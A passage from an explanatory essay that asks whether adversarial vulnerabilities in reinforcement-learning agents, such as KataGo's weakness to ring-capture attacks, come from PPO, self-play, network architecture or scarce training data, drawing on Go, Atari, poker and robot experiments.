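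They prove that the middle can be enormous. Go, for example, contains a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies. In the proof, each player first places stones on its own half of the board in an order that encodes an identification number. Once both numbers are known, whichever player the cycle requires to lose then loses on purpose. Nobody would play Go this way, but the construction shows that the rules of a game of skill do not rule out long cycles.

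To see how such cycles affect training, Czarnecki and colleagues collected about 1,000 players for each of several games, mostly by running search programs at different strengths. They simulated learning with a fixed-size population. At each step, the weakest available player that beat the population on average replaced the population's oldest member. Small populations cycled, but populations above some critical size reached the best strategies in almost every experiment on real games.

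The simulation involved neither a learning network nor PPO, so a poor choice of opponents is enough to cause cycling. But it was deliberately pessimistic, because it used the weakest improvement and a real learner may often find a better one. Czarnecki and colleagues also prove that, in an idealised game made of layers, a large enough population keeps improving, no matter which algorithm supplies the new players, provided each new player beats every current member. The required size depends on the width of the layer, which nobody can calculate for a game like Go. A population that starts with stronger players may need fewer members.

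Cycles shrink near the tip of the spinning top, but a strong player may still be exploitable. The Go program KataGo beats amateurs, amateurs beat its adversaries, and the adversaries beat KataGo. In the idealised game, every player in a higher layer beats every player in a lower one, so all three would have to share a layer. A high win rate against ordinary opponents therefore does not show that a player is near the tip.

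### Too few opponents, or poor generalisation?

Speaking to Filan, Gleave put much of the blame on self-play and poor coverage rather than on deep networks in particular. Any flexible model learns rules of thumb that work on its training games, and an adversary can look for situations where one of those rules fails badly.

One objection to blaming self-play is that a good learner should not need to train on every situation. If each of the 24 numbers describing a humanoid opponent's joints could take just ten distinguishable values, there would be 10²⁴ combinations, and even the longest-trained victim encountered fewer than one in 700 trillion of them. Joint limits rule out many combinations, but no realistic training programme could cover the rest. The runner could play only because its network generalised from a tiny sample. On this reading, self-play left some situations out of training,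 but the bad response to them came from how the network generalised.

The runner and the wrestlers easily beat random and motionless opponents, which were probably unfamiliar to them too. A lack of coverage is therefore not enough to cause failure, which supports part of the objection. The adversary had to find the particular gaps where the network generalised badly.

Non-transitivity does not settle the question either, because it may come partly from the network. Balduzzi and colleagues treat a game between trained agents as a combination of the environment and the agents' architecture. Gleave gave Filan an extreme example, in which a perfect player has a detector that makes it resign against one particular weak opponent. That opponent now beats a nearly perfect player, although the rules of the game have not changed. A penalty shootout could likewise be mostly transitive among people but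 full of cycles among networks with odd reactions.

People seem to generalise better, which suggests that the weakness is avoidable. Gleave mentioned that some respected researchers expect adversarial examples to disappear once classifiers match human accuracy on natural images. But Gleave noted that evolution may have trained human vision against adversaries, such as camouflaged prey. If so, human robustness comes partly from coverage.

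If training against more varied opponents fixed the runner's weakness, that would not show whether narrow self-play or the network had caused it. Even a network that generalises badly can learn the right response to each situation it sees. For a better test, researchers could train the same network with the same update rule against many kinds of opponent but exclude one kind, such as those that lie down. They would then train new adversaries restricted to that kind. If the runner resisted them, varied experience had taught it something general, and narrow self-play would be the better explanation. If it lost to whichever kind they excluded, yet learned to handle each kind once it was included, the network's poor generalisation would be the more likely explanation.

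To blame neural networks in particular, researchers would also have to train a different kind of learner on the same games. If it resisted new adversaries where the network failed, the games contained enough information, but the network didn't learn enough from it. If both failed in the same situations, the games probably lacked the necessary information.

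## What happens when the training algorithm is changed

Researchers have attacked agents that learned without PPO in both ways, by altering what an agent observes and by playing against it.

### Altered screens under three algorithms

Huang and colleagues trained agents to play four Atari games (Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders) with three algorithms: DQN, TRPO and A3C. TRPO is PPO's predecessor, and A3C is another policy-gradient method, in which many copies of the agent play at once and update shared weights. All the agents used the same small convolutional network, which took the last four screens as input, each in greyscale and shrunk to 84 × 84 pixels. For each combination of game and algorithm, they trained five agents and attacked up to three of the best.

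In these experiments, Goodfellow and colleagues' one-step attack shifted every pixel slightly to make the agent's preferred action less likely. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, changing each pixel by at most ε = 0.001 often cut an agent's score by half or more.

Another version of the attack concentrated the same total change on a few pixels. The input contains 84 × 84 × 4 = 28,224 numbers, so at ε = 0.001 the attacker could switch about 28 of them from black to white. For a given ε, this version did the most damage. In Pong, it added a fake ball below the real one.

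All three algorithms produced vulnerable agents, but DQN's were the most vulnerable, especially to small changes spread over the whole screen in Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. Someone who blames PPO would have expected TRPO's agents to be the most vulnerable, because TRPO is the closest of the three to PPO.

The ranking is not very reliable. A DQN agent has no action probabilities, so the attackers had to convert its value estimates into probabilities to compute an attack. The TRPO and A3C agents trained for 200 million steps each, while the DQN agents trained for two days on different hardware. Each score is an average over only ten games, and some combinations, such as A3C in Seaquest, had just one agent good enough to attack.

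Huang and colleagues also computed attacks on one agent and used them on another. These attacks lowered scores less than direct attacks did, especially when the second agent had been trained with a different algorithm. They still lowered scores substantially in most games, and when the attack concentrated on a few pixels, switching algorithms made little difference in most cases. Attacks should not transfer this well if each algorithm created its own weaknesses, so the agents probably shared some. Those could come from the game, the shared architecture or patterns on the screen that are useful to any learner.

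### A benchmark that includes PPO

*RoAd-RL* (Mohan, Kriegl and Schön, 2026) compared PPO with DQN and SAC (soft actor-critic), which reuses stored experience and adds a reward for varied actions. The agents either landed a simulated spacecraft using 8 input numbers or drove on a simulated highway using 25. The attacks changed these inputs by up to 0.05. The table shows each agent's average score across attacks of different sizes, as a share of its score without an attack.

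| Task | Algorithm | One-step attack | Ten-step attack | Attack on the most influential inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landing | DQN | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| Landing | PPO | 1.28 | 1.43 | 1.47 |
| Landing | SAC | 0.97 | 0.59 | 0.80 |
| Highway | DQN | 0.97 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Highway | PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Highway | SAC | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

These figures are little evidence that PPO is robust, even though it seems to be the most robust algorithm here. The PPO lander's best average reward in training was 122.5, compared with 273.4 for DQN and 286.0 for SAC. Mohan and colleagues describe it as operating near a random baseline and warn against reading its scores as robustness. A lander that already scores poorly has little reward to lose, and small changes to its inputs sometimes helped it.

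The PPO driver's score is also suspicious. It stayed at exactly 1.000 in every test, including tests of defences that filtered the inputs and cut the SAC driver's score by up to 85%. Perhaps the PPO driver hardly used its observations.

SAC is not directly comparable with the other two either, because it used continuous controls and the attacks on it had to keep the combined size of all changes within the limit, which is stricter than limiting each change separately. The benchmark also tested only one trained agent for each algorithm and task. It gives no sign that PPO is unusually fragile, but a fair test would need a competent PPO agent and the same attack limit for every algorithm.

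### Go players trained without PPO

None of these agents faced an opponent that had learned to beat it. The best evidence on agents that did comes from Go, in which players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 grid. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and the opponent captures a group by occupying every empty point next to it. Whoever controls more of the board at the end wins.

Modern Go programs mostly follow AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind that learned Go, chess and shogi by self-play. Its network takes a board position and produces two outputs: a probability p(a) for each move a, and a value v that predicts the result. Before each move, the program uses the network to search through possible continuations. After the game, training adjusts the network's weights θ to reduce

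(z − v)² − Σₐ π(a) log p(a) + c‖θ‖²,

where z is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and π(a) is the share of the search that went to move a. The first term improves the predicted result, the second makes the network imitate the search, and the third keeps the weights small. If the network gave a move a probability of 20% but 70% of the search went to it, training pushes the probability towards 70%. This rule has none of PPO's advantage estimates, probability ratios or clipping. The opponent, however, is still the program itself.

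Timbers and colleagues trained a best response to each of two players of this kind. One player learned its value estimates from final results, as in the formula, and the other from its own predictions 25 steps later. The second was much stronger, losing only 23% of the games between them. Yet the best response won about 40% of games against the stronger player and about 20% against the weaker one.

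The two agents differed only in how they learned values, so this is evidence that the update rule can affect how exploitable a player is. But a learned opponent's win rate is only a lower bound on exploitability. When Timbers and colleagues trained the opponent in stages, first against a victim that hardly searched and finally against one that examined 800 positions per move, its win rate rose to about 90%. Later researchers interpreted the same results as a 90% win rate against a victim without search and 65% against one that examined 800 positions. The gap between 20% and 40% may partly reflect how quickly the opponents found the weaknesses.

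The same method also beat a reconstruction of Slumbot, a strong poker program, by about 1.26 big blinds per hand (a big blind is the larger forced bet). Slumbot computes its strategy with counterfactual regret minimisation, which stores a table of choices instead of training a network. So a player can be exploitable without PPO or a neural network. Slumbot solves a simplified version of poker, though, which might explain its weaknesses.

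### KataGo and its search

The Go programs that Timbers and colleagues attacked may not have been superhuman. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) estimate that the programs' strength was between that of a top-300 human player and slightly above that of the best human. Wang and colleagues attacked a stronger program, David Wu's KataGo, which was then the best publicly available. KataGo trains much as AlphaZero does, with additions such as predicting who will own each point on the board. The version they attacked had trained on about 57 million games, using at least 15,881 days of computing on a V100, a common data-centre graphics processor.

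KataGo's search builds a tree of possible continuations, one position at a time. At each position x already in the tree, it follows the move c with the highest

V(c) + α × p(c) × √(S(x) − 1) / (1 + S(c)).

V(c) is the average value of the positions examined after c, from the point of view of the player whose turn it is. S is the number of positions examined from a given point onward, and α sets how much the search explores. Suppose α = 1, and the network gives one move a probability of 90% and a value of 0.6, and another move 1% and 0.5. If those values don't change, KataGo examines about 250 positions after the first move before it tries the second. With enough search, it can therefore find a good move even if its network gave that move a very low probability.

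Search helps less when the value estimates are wrong, because the same network evaluates each new position unless the game has ended. If the network misjudges every position before a capture, the search may have to reach the capture before the average value changes.

### How the adversary learned

Wang and colleagues froze KataGo and trained an adversary against it with AlphaZero-style training. Neither KataGo nor the adversary was trained with PPO. The adversary began with random weights and learned only from its own turns. When its search reached one of KataGo's turns, it used KataGo's network to pick the move. The attackers therefore didn't need to read KataGo's weights, but they had to be able to run its network on any position, which is more access than the robots' attackers had.

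An adversary that has just started training almost never beats KataGo, so it first played against early versions, which the KataGo project had made public. Once it won more than half its games, it moved on to a later version. After it reached the newest version, the attackers raised KataGo's search in steps, up to 131,072 visits per move (a visit is one position examined).

The adversary's network was much smaller than its victim's and needed about a fiftieth as many calculations per position. Training took 2,223 V100-days, about 14% of the compute used to train KataGo. It involved less than 2% as many games as KataGo's training, but the games took a lot of compute because KataGo used so much search in the later ones.

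### The dispute over passing

The team's first adversary won on what many Go players considered a technicality. It claimed one corner and scattered weak stones over the rest of the board. KataGo treated the rest as its own and passed. The adversary then passed too, ending the game. *Pass attack*, a page by FAR AI, a research organisation that took part in the work, explains that KataGo could easily have captured most of the scattered stones by playing on. Because the stones were still there, KataGo got no points for the territory around them, while the adversary got points for its corner.

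This adversary took only 20 V100-days to train and won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo's network predicted after its last move that it would win by an average of 135 points, when it was one move from losing by 86.

Human players would usually agree that the scattered stones were dead and remove them before scoring, so KataGo would have won. Critics therefore suggested that it had passed because it was following human conventions. Wang and colleagues reply that they had switched off KataGo's options for human-style play and used rules it had trained on. The network also receives the rules as input. Wu estimated that between a few percent and 20% of the training data used this rule set, depending on which minor differences one ignores. Passing was therefore a mistake under the rules KataGo was playing by.

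The lack of search is a better objection. In a Reddit thread posted by xutw21, one commenter argued that a system's failure without its safeguards reveals little about the whole system. One of the researchers replied that playing without search was unrealistic but not unheard of, because some bots on a public Go server do it.

The passing attack stopped working when KataGo searched with only 32 visits per move. At 8 visits, the adversary still won 88% of games if it simulated KataGo's search exactly and 15% if it did not. The attack therefore shows that AlphaZero-style training can produce an exploitable network, but it does not show that the complete program is exploitable.

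The weakness was not especially hard to find, either. A script that placed stones at random near the edge won 45% of games when KataGo played black without search. An older KataGo network lost every game to a script that placed stones at random anywhere on the board.

### Capturing a ring of stones

Wang and colleagues then programmed KataGo not to pass until it had secured its territory. The first adversary lost all 1,600 games against this patched version, so they trained a new one. It found a different strategy, now called the cyclic attack:

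1. The adversary places a small group of stones that looks dead.
2. KataGo surrounds the group, and KataGo's own stones join up into a ring.
3. The adversary gradually surrounds the ring from outside while KataGo plays elsewhere.
4. The adversary fills the last empty points next to the ring and captures all of it.

In one game the team analysed in detail, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at over 90% before move 10. The adversary began the inner group on move 20 and started surrounding the ring at about move 74. KataGo could have saved the ring at any time until move 189, with moves that a player with only a few months' experience might find. In most of the adversary's wins, KataGo's estimate stayed above 99% for much of the game and fell sharply shortly before the capture, often just one move before.

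Wu suggested that networks like KataGo's are bad at evaluating groups that loop back on themselves, which are rare in normal games. Wang and colleagues compared the network's activity on two positions that differed by a single stone, only one of which had a complete ring. A few parts of the 26th layer responded very differently to the two positions, but earlier layers did not. This helps locate the error in the network, but it doesn't show whether the architecture or the training caused it.

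The adversary did not depend on the patch. It did just as well against the unpatched program:

| KataGo's visits per move | Games played | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

KataGo is probably stronger than the best human players from about 128 visits. At 10 million visits, it takes over an hour per move on a powerful home computer. The adversary used only 600 visits throughout, yet FAR AI's *Cyclic attack* lists sample games in which it beat KataGo at 10 million visits by between 89.5 and 167.5 points.

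The last two win rates are less precise because each comes from only 50 games. The true rate at 10 million visits could plausibly be from about 58% to 84%. KataGo also ran many searches in parallel at these settings, which makes each visit somewhat less useful. More search clearly helped KataGo, but these games can't show how much it gained between 1 million and 10 million visits.

The adversary itself ranked around 17 kyu, a beginner's level, in over 2,300 games against the public on the Go server KGS.

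### Other programs and human attackers

Wang and colleagues also ran the adversary, without further training, against two other superhuman Go programs that had learned by self-play. It won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero (6.1%) and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo (3.5%). Those rates are low, but even the best human players almost never beat these programs. The adversary was also at a disadvantage because it still chose its moves as if it were facing KataGo.

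People were better at transferring the attack. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned the strategy from the adversary's games and used it without a computer's help. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against the strongest bot then available on KGS, an independently run version of KataGo. Pelrine also gave the bot head starts of 3, 5 and then 9 stones, and won every game. With a 9-stone head start, a human professional would beat virtually anyone. Pelrine also defeated both KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits per move.

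Other players have since used the strategy against ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, FineArt and Sai. The weakness therefore can't be an accident of one training run or a bug in KataGo's code. The adversary's win rates against other programs were probably low because it had adapted so closely to how KataGo plays. However, programs this similar could share a weakness because of their networks, their AlphaZero-style training or self-play, so the strategy's success against them doesn't show which is the cause.

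### Did search make the attack harder?

These results test two claims Gleave made to Filan in 2020. Gleave predicted that a stronger network would still be vulnerable on its own, but that tree search would make an attack much harder because the adversary would have to fool the program even after it had looked ahead.

The first prediction was correct, since KataGo without search lost every game to the cyclic adversary. The second was partly correct. A few visits were enough to defeat the passing attack, and the cyclic adversary cost over 100 times as much to train. (That comparison exaggerates the effect of search, because the second adversary also had to get round the patch.)

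Wang and colleagues tested the effect of search more directly on ten positions from games that KataGo had lost with 1,600 visits per move. A Go expert picked each position as the last point in the game at which KataGo could still have won. The team then let KataGo search longer from those positions.

| Visits | Positions in which KataGo preferred a winning move |
|---|---|
| 1,600 | 0 of 10 |
| 5,000 | 2 of 10 |
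| 50,000 | 5 of 10 |
| 100,000 | 5 of 10 |
| 250,000 | 7 of 10 |
| 500,000 | 8 of 10 |

These games came from an early adversary that had trained only against KataGo with up to 256 visits. The final adversary had trained against much deeper search, and its captures took more moves to complete. Against KataGo with 10 million visits, the capture came an average of 8.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to prevent it, compared with 6.4 in the earlier games. If a program checked ten plausible moves at each turn, looking two moves further ahead would take 100 times as much work. In five positions from games the adversary had won against KataGo at 1 million visits, KataGo still chose a losing move after a billion visits.

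The adversary normally planned as if KataGo did not search, so its predictions got worse as KataGo searched more. An older version of the adversary won all its games when it simulated KataGo's search in full, but fewer when it did not. Some of KataGo's apparent improvement with more search may therefore come from the adversary's poor predictions. The ten positions avoid this problem because the adversary had no moves left to make.

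Gleave was therefore right that search makes attacks harder, but a research team still has the resources to carry one out. Search does not fully protect KataGo because it looks ahead using the same value estimates that are wrong about rings of stones, and this reason has little to do with the update rule.

### What this means for PPO

The Go results show that a strong player can have this kind of weakness without being trained with PPO. KataGo did not learn with PPO or any other policy-gradient method, so PPO's clipping and advantage estimates can't explain why it lost.

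PPO could still have caused the robots' particular failures, because different training methods can leave different weaknesses and the Go experiments did not involve retraining the runner with another algorithm. Those experiments also don't show that the update rule has no effect on how severe the weakness is. The two algorithms can't be ranked by the adversaries' win rates against the runner and KataGo, because the games, networks, attackers' access and training budgets all differed. Results from the two players that Timbers and colleagues attacked, and from the DQN agents in Atari, suggest that the algorithm matters to some extent.

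KataGo and the robots both use neural networks trained through self-play. One result from the passing attack suggests that the training games matter more than any basic limit of the network. Just before the end of the attack's games, the adversary's network predicted that the adversary would win 98.6% of the time, and it won 98.8%. This network was much smaller than KataGo's but had trained on games of this kind, so a neural network can learn to evaluate such positions. Wang and colleagues suspect that KataGo's network failed because the positions were so unlike those in its self-play.

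The evidence is less clear for rings. In four of the ten losses that the team examined, the adversary could have captured the ring but let it escape. This was partly because it modeled KataGo as playing without search, but its own network may also have misjudged some rings. FAR AI's *Adversarial policies in Go* reports that later versions of KataGo trained against such attacks still lost to new ones. These Go programs also all used convolutional networks, so changing the update rule did not show whether a different architecture, such as a transformer, would judge rings correctly.

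## What happens when the network is changed

Besides learning by self-play, the Go programs known to misjudge rings of stones all use convolutional networks, though FineArt and Golaxy only probably do, since their code is private. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer to play Go and then attacked it, to test whether the convolutional architecture caused the error.

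### Why researchers suspected convolutions

In each layer of a convolutional network, a small filter combines the information at each point on the board with the information at its immediate neighbours, usually in a 3 × 3 square. Information therefore moves one point per layer and needs 18 layers to get from one edge of the board to the opposite edge.

David Wu, KataGo's developer, described what such a network might learn in the discussion of *Go has been un-solved*, a 2023 post on the forum LessWrong. To judge whether a group is in danger, it helps to count the group's liberties, which are the empty points next to it. With small filters, an easy method is to pass a running total from stone to stone:

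total at stone i after k layers = total at stone i − 1 after k − 1 layers + liberties of stone i.

Suppose a chain has 20 stones, each with one liberty of its own. If the chain is a line, the total at the far end grows to 20 and stops, because there are no stones beyond the first to add to it. If the two ends join to make a ring, the total never stops growing. After 60 layers it reaches 60, so a ring that is about to die appears to have three times its real number of liberties. This local method works for any group that branches like a tree but fails for one that loops back on itself.

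Wu had some evidence that the closed ring mattered. When Wu edited a misjudged position to break the ring, KataGo judged it correctly, even if the group inside was still surrounded. Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo also badly misjudged rings in Wu's test positions. These checks show which shape causes the mistake, but not that the networks count liberties in this way.

The error might instead involve eyes, which are empty spaces enclosed by a group. A group with two separate eyes is safe from capture. A network could count the same eye repeatedly around a ring, as suggested in the discussion of *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, a post about Leela Zero. This would explain the programs' extreme confidence better, because groups with two or more eyes almost always survive, while a group with many liberties can still die.

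Wu also attributed the mistake to scarce training data, guessing that large rings whose survival is in doubt occur in fewer than one game in 1,000. The simple count works in the other games, so training does little to replace it with a more complicated method. Wu was over 70% confident that the combination of convolutions and scarce data was the main reason for the mistake, but could not predict whether a transformer would do better.

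### Training a transformer to play Go

A transformer uses attention, an operation that lets each part of the input draw on any other part within a single layer. Tseng and colleagues divided the board into about 100 patches of 2 × 2 points. Their network had 16 layers and 29 million weights. They kept KataGo's inputs and output layers and replaced only the convolutional part between them.

The first network was a 4-layer transformer, followed by 8-layer and 16-layer versions. Each larger network trained first on games played by the smaller ones. All the games came from transformers playing themselves, so the final network could not have picked up the weakness by imitating a convolutional player. Training took 563 V100-days, less than 4% of the compute used to train KataGo.

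The transformer was a strong player, but only with a lot of search. Tseng and colleagues estimate that it was about as strong as the best humans at 32,768 visits per move and stronger than any human at 65,536. KataGo reaches that standard with a few hundred visits at most. At 65,536 visits, the transformer ranked as high as ninth on the Go server KGS and won two of three games against professionals. According to FAR AI's *Vision transformer*, it lost the other after misplaying a complicated corner opening that had also troubled earlier programs. It won the rematch after its opponent agreed to avoid that opening.

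### The transformer also misjudged rings

Tseng and colleagues first tried the adversary that had beaten KataGo, without retraining it. It won 2.5% of games against the transformer at 512 visits. This is low, but the adversary loses to amateurs and had never played against a transformer. It had won a similar share, 3.5%, against ELF OpenGo, which uses a convolutional network.

They then trained the adversary further against the transformer. The new version won 78% of games at 65,536 visits, again by surrounding and capturing a ring. It tended to build a smaller group inside the ring and to fill most of the board with stones. The extra training took 409 V100-days, about three quarters of the compute used to train the victim, on top of the 2,223 V100-days used for the original adversary. Relative to the compute used to train the victim, this attack took much more than the one on KataGo. But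 Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert who had beaten KataGo by hand, also beat the transformer with a ring attack.

The transformer's weakness does not seem to be a result of its short training. It appeared early in training and showed no sign of shrinking, and stronger versions of the network were generally more vulnerable to the original adversary than weaker ones.

Tseng and colleagues doubt that adding a few layers to the 16-layer transformer would help. If it had too few layers to follow a large ring, it should do better on small boards, where rings are shorter. But it still lost to the adversary on 13 × 13 boards, and it misjudged a ring that the researchers constructed on an 11 × 11 board. KataGo's weakness had shown up on boards of 12 × 12 and larger, so the transformer had no clear advantage.

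They conclude that convolutions are not the cause, which leaves AlphaZero-style training and deep learning in general as possible causes. They do not rule out that a much deeper transformer or some other architecture would solve the problem.

The experiment shows that a network without convolutions can have this weakness, but not that convolutions make no difference. Tseng and colleagues also trained a small convolutional network by the same method as the transformer. The adversary trained against the transformer beat this network easily too, so it was not exploiting something peculiar to transformers. But the convolutional network became vulnerable to the original adversary at a lower playing strength than the transformer did, which they take as a hint that transformers are marginally more robust. Several of the studies they cite on image classifiers also found transformers modestly more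 robust than convolutional networks, while others disputed this.

The transformer's results fit only part of Wu's explanation. They are consistent with the idea that training games contain too few rings, but not with the idea that small filters are essential to the mistake. Attention gives a network access to the whole board at once, but the network must still learn which stones are connected, and self-play gives it little practice with rings.

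### Combining the two designs

Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) had more success with a hybrid network in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*. It had seven convolutional blocks and three transformer blocks, and they compared it with a network of ten convolutional blocks. Both networks learned to play on a full-sized board from a million games between strong human players.

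Ju and colleagues used 24 games between the original adversary and KataGo. From each game, they took an opening with a ring already on the board and had each network play on from there against the adversary 30 times. The adversary beat the convolutional network in 70.4% of the 720 games and the hybrid in 23.9%. The hybrid also better predicted who would own each point at the end, with an average squared error of 1.07, compared with 2.58 for the convolutional network.

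The improvement is large and probably real, since the margin of error on each win rate is about three percentage points. But the adversary had trained against KataGo and never adapted to the hybrid, and such a test can be very misleading. The pure transformer's losses rose from 2.5% to 78% once the adversary had trained against it, even though the transformer was searching far more in the later games. Ju and colleagues' result shows that the hybrid handles one known set of ring positions better, but a new adversary might still find rings that the hybrid misjudges.

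The convolutional network's 70% loss rate also bears on the self-play explanation, because this network learned by imitating people and never played itself, yet had a similar weakness. If Wu's guess about how rare rings are also applies to the million human games it learned from, fewer than 1,000 of them contained a large ring in danger. The scarcity of examples may matter more than where the games come from. However, the test games began with the ring already in place, and the network was much weaker than KataGo, so some of its losses may have been due to ordinary poor play.

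Stronger transformers are now available for testing. KataGo's *Releases* (2026) lists experimental support for training transformers in May 2026, and *Transformers are here*, from the Go analysis service AI Sensei, reports that KataGo has since released transformer networks that analyse games significantly better at about the same speed. This gain in ordinary strength does not guarantee that the networks will resist adversarial attacks. Even if they did resist them, the architecture might not be the reason, because KataGo's training has included ring positions since December 2022.

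### A robot with twelve inputs

Changing the architecture does not shrink the input, and a Go board has hundreds of points where an opponent can play. Gleave and colleagues suspected that victims are easier to attack when the adversary controls more of what they observe. In *Observed Adversaries in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Lim and Soh (2022) tried the attack on a victim that observes very little.

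In their simulation, a robot carries two boxes to a cart while a simulated human walks about on the other side of a road. Neither can cross the road, so the human's position is irrelevant to the task. The robot receives 12 numbers: the coordinates of the robot, the human, both boxes and the cart, and how many boxes each agent is holding. These numbers describe the situation completely, and the human controls at most three of them.

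Lim and Soh used PPO to train five robots, each controlled by a network with two hidden layers of 64 units, alongside a human who moved at random. They then froze each robot's network and used PPO to train three adversarial humans against it. A robot can earn up to 6 points, minus 0.005 for each timestep it takes, and an episode lasts at most 500 timesteps.

With the random human, every robot scored close to the maximum, but at least three of the five did much worse against one or more of their own adversaries. The largest drop in average score was 126%, to below zero. Typically, the adversary loitered near a corner of the map, and the robot stopped on its way to the second box and stood still for the rest of the episode. A robot that delivers one box and then freezes scores 3 − 2.5 = 0.5 points.

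Some adversaries also worked on robots they had not been trained against. One lowered such a robot's average score by 6.05 points, so not all the failures were specific to a single training run.

This kind of failure therefore does not require a large input. The geometric theorems about high-dimensional spaces do not explain it, because they guarantee nothing useful in so few dimensions. Poor perception cannot be the cause either, because the robot received the exact positions of everything that mattered.

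High dimension may still make victims more vulnerable by making experience harder to collect. If each number can take ten distinguishable values, a humanoid's joints have 10²⁴ possible combinations, while the human's two coordinates have only 100. A training partner can visit all 100 but not all 10²⁴. This explanation does not depend on what the geometry implies about nearby errors.

Lim and Soh's last experiment supports this account. They had trained the earlier robots with a human who picked a new random direction at every step and so tended to stay in the same area. They replaced that human with one who walked in each direction for 5 to 15 steps, which covered much more of the map. Robots trained with the new human, using the same network and algorithm, kept an average score of at least 5.27 against all 15 adversaries. Lim and Soh do not specify whether they trained new adversaries against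 these robots. If they reused the old ones, the robots may have other weaknesses that a new adversary would find.

These robots trained without self-play or any opponent, so narrow experience was apparently enough to leave them with the weakness. Lim and Soh ended by asking whether the root cause was a fundamental limitation of neural network policies or a quirk of PPO. Their experiments could not answer this because every robot had a neural network policy trained with PPO.

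### Limiting how strongly a network can react

A developer could keep the neural network but limit its sensitivity, which is usually measured by the Lipschitz constant L from Bubeck and Sellke's theorem. Limiting each layer limits the whole network, because the layers' limits multiply. If three layers can magnify a difference between inputs by at most 2, 1.5 and 1, the network can magnify it by at most 2 × 1.5 × 1 = 3.

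Such a limit gives a guarantee against observation attacks. Suppose a policy picks the action with the highest score, and that score exceeds the next highest by a margin m. An attacker who changes the input by a distance d can lower the top action's score by at most Ld and raise any other action's score by at most Ld. The policy's choice therefore stays the same as long as d is less than m/(2L). With m = 0.6 and L = 3, no change smaller than 0.1 can alter the action.

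An adversarial policy doesn't have to make small changes, so the guarantee is much less useful against one, and in Go it is useless. Suppose the network outputs 1 for a certain win and −1 for a certain loss. One extra stone can turn a win into a loss, so if the network judges every position correctly, its output must be able to change by 2 when a single input changes by 1, and L must be at least 2. But any two different arrangements of stones differ by at least 1 in some input, so a network with L = 2 could give them any values between −1 and 1, including the wrong value for every ring.

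The limit could do more in the robot games, where inputs vary continuously. Gleave and colleagues' blindfolded runner is an extreme case, because it had no sensitivity to the opponent's movements. It almost always beat the adversary but lost most of its games against normal blockers. A milder limit might give a better compromise if the runner could still react enough to get past a normal blocker.

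In Lim and Soh's task, the human is irrelevant, so a robot could ignore the human entirely without performing worse. Yet after training, the first-layer weights on the human's position were still above zero, even in the robots that resisted the adversaries. A network can evidently resist these adversaries without ignoring them at the first layer. The resistant robots may have learned suitable responses to the human, or their later layers may have cancelled the effect.

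### Victims that are not neural networks

Every victim compared so far is a neural network. Other kinds of policy respond differently to unfamiliar situations, and each has its own problems.

A linear rule multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. If an opponent moves a joint ten times further from its usual position, that joint's effect on the output also grows tenfold. The rule has no built-in protection against extreme postures. Its simplicity doesn't protect it from observation attacks either, as Goodfellow and colleagues found with a classifier that had no hidden layers.

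A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether the opponent's hip angle is above 0.5 radians, and gives the same response to every case with the same answers. Once the angle is above the highest threshold, bending the hip further doesn't change the response. An adversary therefore can't exploit the tree by pushing an input far outside its normal range, as it might with a network. But the tree may have learned its response to some combinations of answers from very few examples, and an adversary could look for those combinations.

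A table stores a separate choice for each situation, so it does not generalise. It can be extremely robust in a game small enough for it to cover every situation. The conventional solver in Rudolph and colleagues' experiments used tables and came far closer to an equilibrium than a network trained by self-play. That comparison changed the learning method as well as the policy, so the difference can't all be attributed to the network. In larger games, a table has to treat many situations as if they were the same. Slumbot does this, and a reconstruction of it lost to a learned opponent, so avoiding neural networks is not enough to make a player safe.

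These examples don't compare victims matched in skill and experience. A weak victim may lose to an adversary simply because it loses to most opponents, or it may have little reward left to lose, like the PPO lander. Skill can also change vulnerability within a single architecture, as it did for the transformer. A difference in vulnerability between a network and a much weaker decision tree could therefore come from skill alone.

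Suppose instead that a tree-based runner learned from the same games as the original and also beat the normal blocker 53% of the time. The original won only 14% of games against its adversary. If new adversaries reduced the tree's win rate as far, the weakness would probably not be specific to neural networks. If adversaries trained with as much effort could not reduce it much, the same games would have been enough to train a robust player, and the way the network generalises would become the most likely cause. Comparing two neural networks can't distinguish these possibilities, because both may generalise badly for the same reason.

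A good enough victim is hard to find. Go programs from before the neural network era were far weaker than KataGo. A task like Lim and Soh's is more promising, since a decision tree or even a coarse table might perform well with 12 inputs.

Human players are the closest thing in Go to a victim that isn't a neural network. Tseng and colleagues report that an amateur can defend against all of their ring attacks virtually every time, usually by capturing the group inside the ring before the ring itself is in danger. So a player can be far weaker than KataGo overall and still judge these positions correctly. But the adversaries trained against programs, and nobody can hold a person's play fixed and search for mistakes over millions of games. People also learn from explanations, not only from games, so their success doesn't show that KataGo's games contained enough information to learn to judge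 these positions.

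## Whether other training makes the same network robust

If KataGo's training games contained too little information about rings, training on different games might fix the weakness without any change to the network. Researchers have tried this in Go and have made similar changes to training in robot games and poker.

If a network loses to adversaries after self-play but resists them after some other training, it can represent a robust policy, so the weakness is not inherent to the architecture. If it still loses, the result is less conclusive, because the architecture may be at fault or nobody may have found the right training yet.

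A defence works only if the finished player also withstands new adversaries that researchers later train to beat it. The retrained runner, for example, learned to beat its first adversary but then lost 88% of its games to a new one.

### Showing KataGo more rings

David Wu added rings to KataGo's training soon after learning of the cyclic attack. From December 2022, 0.08% of the program's self-play games began from hand-made positions based on the attack. The share grew to a few tenths of a percent as online players found more examples. KataGo still played only against itself. (The project also adopted a new network design in 2023, but it was another convolutional one.)

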